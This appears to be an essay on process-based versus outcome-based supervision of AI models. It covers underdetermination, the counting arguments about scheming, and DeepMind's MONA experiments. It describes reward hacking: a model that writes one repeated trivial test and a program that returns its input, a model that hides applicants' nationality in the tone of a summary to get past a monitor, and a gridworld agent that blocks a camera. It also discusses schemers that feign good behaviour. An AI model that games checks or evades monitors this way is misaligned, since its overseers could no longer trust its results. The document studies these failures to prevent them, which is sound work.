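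W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He described beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, could conclude that they are on the wrong street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Each conclusion would reconcile the person's beliefs with the experience, though Quine didn't think all of them were sensible.

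The encyclopedia also gives an analogy with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many. For example, $y = x$ and $y = x^2$ both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). A third point at (2, 2) eliminates $y = x^2$, but for any number $c$ the curve

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

passes through all three points. At $x = 3$ its height is $3 + 6c$, which could be anything. The third point fixes the height at 2 but doesn't fix the height at 3 unless something else favours small values of $c$. Step labels are like that third point. They constrain what the model writes on the training problems, and anything they imply about new problems depends on inductive bias.

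Saul Kripke's problem about rules, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is closer to the regress from task to step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit this suggestion, and if it is right, they should answer 5 to go on using the word as before. The person might cite a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way, and can do the same to any further rule that explains it.

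Kripke's sceptic doesn't accept an appeal to the person's dispositions either. People can't add numbers too large for them to handle, so a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything they are disposed to do. The sceptic also rejects an appeal to the simplicity of addition. Kripke presented Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, did not endorse it.

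Checking a solver's working as well as its answers wouldn't remove this ambiguity, because correct working on small numbers is compatible with strange behaviour on large ones. But Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the person means, and the designers of a neural network don't have that problem. They can run the network on 68 + 57 and see what it does. They can't run it on every problem it will be given, so there are facts about its behaviour that they don't know, but they can learn more of them by testing.

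Larry Laudan thought philosophers had concluded far too much from underdetermination. In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), he separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The nonuniqueness thesis is that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. The much stronger egalitarian thesis is that the evidence supports all rivals equally well, so believing the earth is flat would be as sound as believing it is a slightly flattened sphere. Laudan argues that Quine showed at most that a theory can be made logically compatible with the evidence, not that the evidence supports it.

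One of his examples comes from Bayesian statistics. If one theory starts out nine times as probable as another and both predict the observations equally well, it is still nine times as probable afterwards. Similarly, many hidden computations can earn the same step reward without being equally likely to result from training.

The encyclopedia's reply on Quine's behalf is that the rules scientists use to choose between theories are also part of the web of belief, so they can be revised too. This has less force against the training analogy, because a model's starting weights and the training algorithm favour some computations over others whether or not anyone could justify the preference. But Laudan relied on scientists having good rules for choosing theories, and nothing guarantees that training favours the computations its designers would choose.

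### Three versions of the reply

Laudan's distinction is useful here because the statement that every step is an outcome can support three different conclusions:

1. Some ambiguity remains after people judge the steps.
2. As much ambiguity remains as before.
3. The remaining ambiguity is where the danger lies.

Some ambiguity does remain, as the formula for the step reward proves for any judge who sees only the written steps. This doesn't refute premise 4, which holds only that rewarding steps narrows the set of policies. A judge who rejects "there are 2 days in a day" gives a lower reward to policies that write such sentences, though many others still earn full marks. But the remaining ambiguity does refute the idea that people know a system's method once they have approved its steps.

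It is harder to say whether as much ambiguity remains as before. The probability that training produces a policy designers would reject is a more useful measure than the number of policies, which may be infinite both before and after, as with the curves. The invented percentages below show how step rewards could affect that probability.

| Training | Sound steps and computation | Flawed written steps | Approved steps, unwanted computation |
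|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Step reward, if it removes flawed policies | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Step reward, if it only improves their writing | 60% | 0% | 40% |

In the second row, training never produces the policies with flawed steps, and the other two kinds keep their relative proportions, so the total probability of an unwanted policy falls from 40% to 14%. In the third row, the flawed policies learn to write steps that judges approve and otherwise compute as before, so the total stays at 40%. The claim that nothing has improved is true in the third row and false in the second.

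We can't determine which row is closer to reality from the formula or from most existing measurements. Ding and colleagues' penalty made flawed working less common, but they measured the drop by reading the solutions. We would expect such a drop under both step-reward rows, and only experiments on the hidden computation could distinguish them.

Byrnes's own view is closest to the claim about danger. He distinguishes two cases. In the first, a system gradually learns harmful behaviour because people fail to notice it and keep rewarding it. In the second, a system behaves well throughout training and then suddenly turns on its overseers. He regards the second case as a massive unsolved problem that process supervision doesn't make easier. Training rewards unseen thinking that leads to better printouts, so it encourages the system to plan ahead, invent strategies, predict the auditors and recognise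 its own confusions, all of which a system that intended harm could use.

A system with the abilities to do harm won't necessarily want to, and Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how likely it is to develop such goals. Karnofsky accepts that a system could acquire unintended goals under process supervision, but thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes thinks that some long-term goals will probably develop. Neither offers measurements, and Byrnes warns that his view may not apply to language models, because he bases it on an expectation that advanced AI will learn a model of the world and estimate the value of situations in it, roughly as he thinks the brain does. He also doesn't think that everything step judgments leave open is dangerous. He tentatively agrees with Karnofsky that a tendency to propose steps that look better than they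 are would not lead to a catastrophe.

The claim about danger can be true even where process supervision works fairly well. In the second row of the table, every remaining unwanted policy has a hidden fault, and the probability of a hidden fault has risen from 10% to 14%. Step rewards reduce expected harm here only if a hidden fault is less than seven times as harmful as a visible one. If it were twenty times as harmful, step rewards would increase expected harm, even though far fewer policies would be faulty. Supporting this version of the reply therefore requires evidence about how harmful the faults are, as well as how frequent.

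### Limiting the computation between checks

Ought's post already contains a partial answer, a proposal to limit both the amount of computation that nobody can inspect and the amount of uninterpretable information passed between parts of a system. Byrnes recognised this as a different idea from Karnofsky's and left it out of his evaluation, though he commented on its consequences.

Ought's separately trained components would apply these limits. To answer a question using the web, one network could turn the question into search queries, another pick out relevant extracts, and a third summarise them. People can read everything that passes between the networks. The system can also divide a task into steps itself, so designers needn't plan every division in advance.

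Each network still contains hidden computation, so the ambiguity remains, but it is less likely to matter. Ought was most worried about systems that conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow, and argued that limited computation and memory make this less likely. Byrnes is open to a version of the argument for language models, since a single pass through the network, which produces one small piece of text, may not allow enough computation to devise and carry out a dangerous plan. He is more concerned about an hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet, but says he doesn't know where between these extremes the danger begins.

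His main objection is that the same limit would make the system much less useful. If each step involved only a little hidden processing, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal, but he would also doubt that the system could get much done. Discovering something new takes a lot of thinking that is hard to put into words, and a short step can be hard to judge without the thinking behind it. In his example, a system designing an airplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature was used to temper the steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design to tell it apart from a thousand similar questions that lead nowhere.

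The history of machine learning gives Byrnes some support. Ought acknowledges that computer vision and language processing began with more structured systems, which were replaced by systems trained end to end that performed much better. But the process reward models of Lightman and colleagues chose more correct answers than their outcome reward model did. Byrnes allows that process supervision may not reduce the performance of present systems, and may even improve it. He expects a large loss only as AI comes close to transforming society. Mathematics problems also favour process supervision, since a reader can often check a line from the few lines above it, whereas the question about the bolts depends on the whole design.

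Ought replies that end-to-end training isn't always possible. Training a system on a vaccine's effects over several decades would mean waiting decades to observe them. For tasks like this, a system made of short steps doesn't have to match one trained on outcomes, because there are no outcomes to train on, but people do have to be able to judge the steps.

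## The reply that the task and the starting model settle the method

Someone could accept that outcome rewards don't determine a model's written steps, and that step rewards don't determine its hidden computation, but still doubt that either matters much in practice. In some tasks a model can hardly ever reach the right result without sound steps, so rewarding the result rewards those steps too. Training also doesn't choose at random among methods that score the same, so a bad method may be unlikely even if many exist.

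### Learning about steps from answers

An early experiment by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school math gave evidence that training on answers can teach a model about steps. Across 913 steps, their outcome reward model's step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a scorer that has read only the start of a solution can't foresee later mistakes. If a solution first goes wrong on line 4, line 1 has a positive step label because it is correct, but a negative outcome label because the final answer is wrong. A scorer that has read only line 1 will probably approve it, in agreement with the step label. But the researchers report similar results for the last step alone, when the scorer has read the whole solution. They suspect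 that it is simpler for a model to learn to recognise correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

They also used an outcome reward model to train the solver that had seen only five worked examples. Trace error was 12.4% when they rewarded that solver for final answers directly and 5.5% when they rewarded it with the reward model's scores, although nobody had labelled any steps for either version. In both cases an outcome reward model also picked which solution to submit. But if we count only the errors that both raters marked, the figures are 2.1% and 2.6% respectively, so the whole improvement is in errors that only one rater marked.

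Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics. It may depend on how hard it is to compute an answer without working through the steps, and on how rarely a wrong step leads to a right answer.

### A judge rewarded only for its verdicts

Fan, Cong and colleagues took the idea much further in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They trained language models to judge solutions instead of writing them. The model reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution divided into paragraphs. It thinks in writing, marks each paragraph as valid or invalid, and then says whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of how it marked the paragraphs. But the training algorithm, a version of GRPO, makes whole responses more or less likely, so if responses that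 check the paragraphs carefully tend to end in the right verdict, careful checking becomes more common.

The researchers call the method TIPS, for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision. They trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only by whether the answer was right, and tested on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. Training raised the F1 score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 85.2. F1 is high only if the model both locates errors and passes sound solutions. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on machine-made step labels scored 78.3. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored higher than all of them, at 87.9.

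Better mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the model's improvement. In a control experiment on a sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, rewards for solving problems barely changed the ProcessBench score (63.8 before, 62.8 after), while TIPS raised it to 77.7. The improvement also depended on the written thought. When the researchers had the sister model give its labels without thinking first, TIPS raised the score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

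Two PhD-level annotators checked the sister model's judgments of 60 solutions. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 and had also explained it correctly in 38 of those. In the other nine, it put the error in the right place for the wrong reason, which is a small example of the original problem.

### When judging answers requires information about steps

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information a judge's written thought must contain about the steps. The bound uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an event with a 5% probability has about 0.29 bits.

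Let $D$ be whether the answer is right and $Y$ the true labels of all the steps. Let $R$ be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, and $Z$ the thought it then writes. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given $R$. The information that the thought adds about the answer is the reduction in that uncertainty:

$$I(Z; D \mid R) = H(D \mid R) - H(D \mid R, Z)$$

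The model bases its verdict on $R$ and $Z$. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, the uncertainty that remains given $R$ and $Z$ is at most $H_b(P_e)$, the entropy of an event with that probability. This is a case of a standard result called Fano's inequality, and it gives

$$I(Z; D \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e)$$

To get from the answer to the steps, we can calculate the information that the thought carries about both together. Starting with the steps or starting with the answer must give the same total:

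$$I(Z; Y \mid R) + I(Z; D \mid Y, R) = I(Z; D \mid R) + I(Z; Y \mid D, R)$$

The last term can't be negative. The second term can't exceed $H(D \mid Y, R)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the steps are known. Therefore

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

In words, the information about the steps is at least the difficulty of the verification, minus the error in the verdicts, minus the uncertainty the steps leave about the answer.

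Suppose a model starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the answer and gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, which accounts for 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is right, so the uncertainty that remains given the steps might be only 0.1 bits. The thought must then carry at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps.

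Suppose a task has two options, and 70% of solutions contain an invalid step but still pick the right option half the time, while sound solutions always pick it. A flawed solution leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its result and a sound one leaves none, so the average is 0.7 bits. The sum is then 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.7 = −0.09, so the bound guarantees nothing. The model could give accurate verdicts without examining the steps, perhaps by solving the problem itself. The guarantee also disappears if the model can immediately tell whether an answer is right, because the first term is close to zero.

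The bound is weak even in favourable cases. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the bound can guarantee at most 1 bit of information, but finding the first wrong step among eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits. A thought that showed only that the answer was wrong, and therefore that some step probably was, could satisfy the bound without locating the mistake. The ProcessBench scores are much better evidence that these models can locate errors.

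### Tasks where unsound steps also succeed

Fan and colleagues applied the same training to the task of judging agents, which are systems that search for information, call tools or deal with customers over many turns. The gains were smaller.

| Starting model | Mathematics (ProcessBench F1) | Agent tasks (first errors located) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 63.8 to 77.7 | 42.5% to 45.0% |
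| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3 to 85.2 | 43.7% to 49.1% |

The two columns use different measures, so their gains aren't directly comparable. But the researchers found that each point of improvement in the verdicts improved step judgments more in mathematics than in agent tasks. A third model, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, improved by 4.5 points on average across the agent tasks, though it gained 17.2 points on one set and lost 3.2 on another.

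Their explanation is that an agent's steps are weaker evidence of whether it succeeded. An agent can fail because it never ran a search it needed, even if no step it took was clearly wrong.

Mathematics can fall between these cases. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and 30% of those have flawed working, about the share Ding and colleagues measured. Then about 23% of flawed solutions reach the right answer, and knowing whether a solution is flawed leaves about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is right. If the judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 0.2 bits.

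It also matters that TIPS trains judges, because finding wrong steps helps a judge predict the verdict. A solver that reaches the right answer through a wrong step still gets the full reward, so its training does not encourage it to look for errors. That fits the control experiment, in which rewards for solving problems did not improve the model's ability to find errors, and Ding and colleagues' finding that the share of flawed working stayed steady during outcome training. So the task can settle the method, but only to the extent that unsound steps lose reward.

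### Whether the number of bad methods matters

When good and bad methods earn the same reward, there are usually far more bad ones. Researchers have debated whether this means training will probably find a bad one, mainly in connection with a more alarming possibility than careless arithmetic.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AI systems might be schemers, which perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer and an honest system could earn the same reward throughout training. If scheming is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give a system reason to scheme, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to perform well. The strict form of the counting argument is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer because there are more kinds of schemers than non-schemers that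 perform well.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets the 992 right could give any answer to the rest. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly all the remaining problems wrong. Yet networks trained in this way learn to solve problems outside the training set.

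Training data can leave a network's function underdetermined without causing harm. Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These networks got nearly everything right in training but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but arrived at one that fitted the training data equally well and scored 98.5% on the test.

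In Belrose and Pope's view, the mistake in both counting arguments is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that takes a middle position, illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side depends on how the chord was chosen:

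- Choosing its two endpoints at random gives 1/3.
- Choosing a random point on a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles, gives 1/2.
- Choosing its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, a count of methods gives no probability until someone specifies how training picks among them.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version of the argument more compelling. In this version, the many ways of ending up with a schemer mean only that scheming deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that people could have made the same argument about overfitting, and that the evidence has since proved it wrong.

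Other critics said the essay was wrong to count functions, because training sets a network's weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Suppose a tiny network has 20 weights that can each be 0 or 1. One simple rule fits the training data and requires particular values for 5 of the weights. Eight erratic functions also fit, and each requires particular values for 15. The erratic functions outnumber the rule eight to one. But the rule leaves 15 weights free, so $2^{15}$ = 32,768 settings produce it, whereas each erratic function has only $2^5$ = 32 settings, or 256 for all eight. If we count settings, the rule is 128 times as likely as the erratic functions combined. So the success of neural networks is evidence against counting functions, but not against every kind of counting.

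One of these critics also said that scheming differs from overfitting. Extra examples eliminate wrong methods of addition, but they don't eliminate a schemer, because it gives the right answers in training whatever its goal. The same critic conceded that counting would provide negligible evidence if we had other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests. Carlsmith warns in his report that counting can leave out the full power of the selection pressure in training. For instance, schemers have to do extra reasoning, which may lower their performance. He still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods, while Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less. Both sides accept that there are many possible schemers, so this large difference comes from their disagreement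 about what training favours.

The 2026 post treats counts of possible goals as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train systems. One commenter objected that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of the possibilities under almost any description that doesn't build them in. The author replied that, of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for natural selection to produce legs. We don't know whether training selects for safe goals in the same way, and we can't find out by counting goals.

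This seems right, and it limits the role of premise 1 in the argument for process supervision. Premise 3 covers whether an unwanted policy is probable and not just possible, which depends on evidence about training.

### When a harmless tie stops being harmless

Belrose and Pope also question whether ties matter if the methods behave alike in practice. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection can't distinguish them. Belrose and Pope think selection only has to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to encounter, and that the same goes for training.

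That is reassuring as long as the situations stay the same. If someone scatters black pellets around the pond, it matters what the frog was aiming at. Designers who care about method usually have changes like this in mind.

A commenter on the essay described an experiment in which such a change mattered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. Running to the right and looking for the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin to random positions in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to look for it. The commenter found this encouraging, because a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes and the agent didn't learn one of those. But in the original training, where a simple alternative earned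 the same reward as the intended method, the agent learned the alternative.

### What the starting model contributes

Training tends to find solutions near the model it starts from, so when sound and unsound reasoning earn the same reward, a good starting model can lead training to the sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues provide some evidence of this. After final-answer training, trace error was 12.1% for the model that had first imitated written solutions and 19.8% for the one that had seen only five worked examples, though the training procedures also differed slightly.

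Fan and colleagues saw a sharper contrast with TIPS. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging answers, but its ability to locate wrong steps peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it found a shortcut for detecting wrong solutions without locating the errors. A version of the same model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both and kept its gains. The task and the reward were the same for both models, so they couldn't have determined the method by themselves.

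In both comparisons, the better starting model had already learned to imitate written reasoning. Uesato and colleagues count imitation of human-written solutions as process supervision. Someone who relies on a good starting model may therefore be relying on earlier process supervision. The DeepSeek example is less clear, because DeepSeek had used rewards for final answers to train the model that wrote the reasoning.

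A developer also needs a way to tell whether the starting model is good enough. The reward didn't reveal the problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the model's verdicts were improving while its step judgments got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when the verdicts stop improving and the responses start to shorten, and they say this helped in their experiments. But they discovered the decline in step judgments by comparing them with ProcessBench's step labels.

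## The case for limiting how far ahead training rewards

Supervising a model's steps could be worthwhile even if it never determines how the model produces them. Holden Karnofsky defends it for the more modest aim of keeping training from reinforcing plans that succeeded in ways nobody understood. When reward depends on whether a plan works, one that succeeds by tampering with a measurement gets at least as much reward as an honest one. The system gains nothing by tampering if its reward instead depends on whether people find the plan sensible before anyone knows the result.

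Karnofsky proposed this limit in 2022 in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, as one of many precautions for an imaginary AI company. The system produces a plan, and its reward depends on whether people think the plan makes sense. It could still gain by misleading the person who reads the plan, but reading and approving a plan is a fairly simple process, and much easier to protect than everything the plan might affect in the outside world.

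### Auditing steps without seeing the results

Karnofsky describes the procedure more exactly in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments. The system thinks about what to do next for up to some maximum time, does it, and repeats. Most steps have no effect on training. Occasionally, overseers pick a step at random, have the system generate several alternatives, question its reasoning at length, and train it towards the alternative they like best, without carrying any of them out. He accepts that such a system has plenty of opportunity to do harm. He claims only that training never pushes it towards harm, and this doesn't require any way of reading the network's hidden computation.

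Byrnes found a gap in this. In his example, a system with unrestricted internet access has to start the project on cheaper lidar. It breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, and then proposes an excellent first step. The overseers see only the proposal, so rewarding it also reinforces the break-in. Karnofsky replied that overseers could restrict what the system does while it generates the alternatives for an audit.

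Byrnes's own version is stricter. The system has no internet connection or contact with people while it thinks, although it can use a stored copy of the internet. Each training update also applies only to what the system did since its previous step, so a reward for a good third step doesn't reinforce the first step that made it possible.

Although Byrnes is otherwise a critic of process supervision, he agrees in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that this solves the narrower problem of harmful behaviour that training gradually strengthens. A system might conceivably break out of its confinement by accident and so earn a better score, but he thinks ordinary computer security could prevent that.

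### What MONA maximises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. To see what they changed, let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action the system takes and $r$ the reward. An action can be a whole response, such as a set of tests for a program. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose the action that maximises

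$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The second term is the expected reward from all later steps up to the last one, $T$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. Because of the second term, training reinforces a step that earns no reward itself if it leads to high rewards later, even if no person could have explained why it would. This is how reinforcement learning discovers long plans, including ones that people don't understand.

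MONA drops the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place. It trains the policy to maximise

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, but the overseer can look as far ahead as they like. They must make the forecast without observing what the action leads to, because when the researchers calculated approval from outcomes in one experiment, the unwanted behaviour returned.

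Developers can cut each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and then run an ordinary training algorithm. Uesato and colleagues had earlier done something similar by treating each line of a solution as its own episode. The usual practice of adding step rewards to an ordinary training run keeps the second term, so each step is still rewarded for what later steps earn.

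### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about this difference, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could earn more by setting that variable directly. In the diagram, this is true exactly when arrows lead from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts towards its objective. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the moment when the agent chooses $a_i$:

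- An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every situation $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
- A MONA agent has an incentive to control $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but no later situation or reward.

Here $s_i$ includes the immediate effect of the action. The proof for the ordinary agent follows the path

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

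An ordinary RL agent's objective includes the reward $r_j$ from any later step $j$, so the agent has an incentive to control everything on the path from its action $a_i$ to $r_j$. A MONA agent's actions affect later situations in the same way, but no later reward counts towards its choice of $a_i$, so it has no incentive to control what is on that path.

The agent still has an incentive to control its approval, including by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues exactly the training objective. A trained network might not, so the result doesn't address Byrnes's worry that a system could develop long-term goals because they happen to help it pass audits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Even a perfectly short-sighted agent could stumble on a harmful plan if the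 first step happened to look good. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans.

### The model that set its own tests

In their coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a Python problem and wrote ten tests for it, each giving an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program, and its reward for the program depended mainly on the share of its own tests that passed. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test for whether the input was valid and the expected output correct. The researchers deliberately excluded from this scoring whether the tests covered the whole problem.

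The researchers trained ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, giving both methods the same rewards for each step. They measured the programs' real quality with tests that the model had not written. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what the model explored and learned, which makes the experiment less like normal training.

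After about 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had reduced the obvious mistakes in the programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, whereas the MONA model included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model was clearly exploiting the reward. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that passed every test by returning its input unchanged. It later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

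The ordinary runs earned more reward in training than the MONA runs, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. Models tried the trick under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

This is because the score for the tests counted one-tenth as much toward the reward as the score for the program. The program scores in the table are invented, and the table omits the smaller adjustments, such as a penalty for long programs.

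| | Varied tests and an honest program | One easy test repeated, and a program that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training compares when the model writes tests | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| What MONA compares when the model writes tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The length penalty made the trick more attractive still. At 0.002 per character, writing "return A" instead of "return sorted(A)" saved 0.016.

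This attempt gets full marks for process, because the repeated test was valid and correct and the program passed it. Under Premise 4, rewarding steps should narrow the possibilities towards methods people endorse, but here the step rewards alone did not exclude a method that nobody would endorse. The researchers excluded it by cutting the link between the program's score and the choice of tests. A judge who checked coverage would probably have caught the trick too, so the result doesn't show that step rewards can never exclude it. The researchers left coverage unchecked to represent flaws that a real overseer wouldn't know to look for.

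A second experiment shows that a model can hide information in a step that its judge approves. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

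In five runs, ordinary training exceeded that limit while rarely triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it praised the Welsh woman's "very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned that the English woman had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and was already roughly the best possible without using nationality. The monitor may not be why the ordinary model conveyed nationality indirectly, since a run that accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality had much the same result.

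### Longer plans in a small grid

The language-model experiments had only two steps. To test longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated grid, usually four squares by four, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended plan takes 6 moves and the trick takes 20, the intended plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

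The researchers varied the training horizon, meaning how many steps ahead rewards counted, from one step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary training). With a one-step horizon, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. The overseer's forecast came from a policy that did the task as intended, and the researchers added random noise to represent worse overseers. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task well at some horizon without blocking the camera. With no forecast, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

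The researchers also tested whether MONA works only by making the agent less likely to discover the trick. They used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. It unlearned the trick and began pushing in a single box, after about as much training as an untrained network needed. A lower chance of discovery can't explain this result, because the agent was already using the trick when training began.

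The gridworld gave MONA an advantage, because the forecast came from a policy already known to behave properly. Overseers of a difficult real task wouldn't have one. The safe horizon also depended on how many steps the trick took. Longer horizons remained safe in a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. Designers of a real system won't know the length of the shortest harmful plan, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it conservatively.

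Another of their experiments was inconclusive. They had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their opening bids, but always went back to competing, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. Still, the three published successes all come from settings where agents did learn the unwanted plan under ordinary training, so we can't tell from them how often that would happen elsewhere.

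Independent evidence is scarce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a preprint, reproduces the gridworld and extends it to learned approval. This is useful because real overseers would often have to train a model to give approval, but the gridworld is the setting least like a language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes MONA among its remedies for deception by AI agents.

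### What carries over to ties

In all three successful experiments, the unwanted plan received more reward than the intended one. These are therefore mainly cases of misspecification, and they don't directly test what happens when the two plans receive equal reward.

But in the coding experiment, the judge gave varied tests and repeated tests the same score, so the reward for writing tests favored neither. Ordinary training pushed the model toward repeated tests, because easy tests led to a higher score for the program. MONA removed that pressure, but the judge still scored both kinds of tests the same. This turned misspecification into underdetermination, so something other than the reward had to determine which tests the model wrote.

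The most likely explanation is the starting model, whose tests were usually correct, if somewhat narrow. MONA did not reward making them trivial. But it also would not have discouraged a model that started out writing trivial tests, and the judge might even have scored those tests slightly higher, since easy tests are less likely to contain mistakes. The agent in the gridworld could unlearn its trick because the overseer's forecast favoured the intended plan. A short horizon can remove an incentive to use a bad method, but training can encourage a good method only if the judgment it relies on distinguishes between the two.

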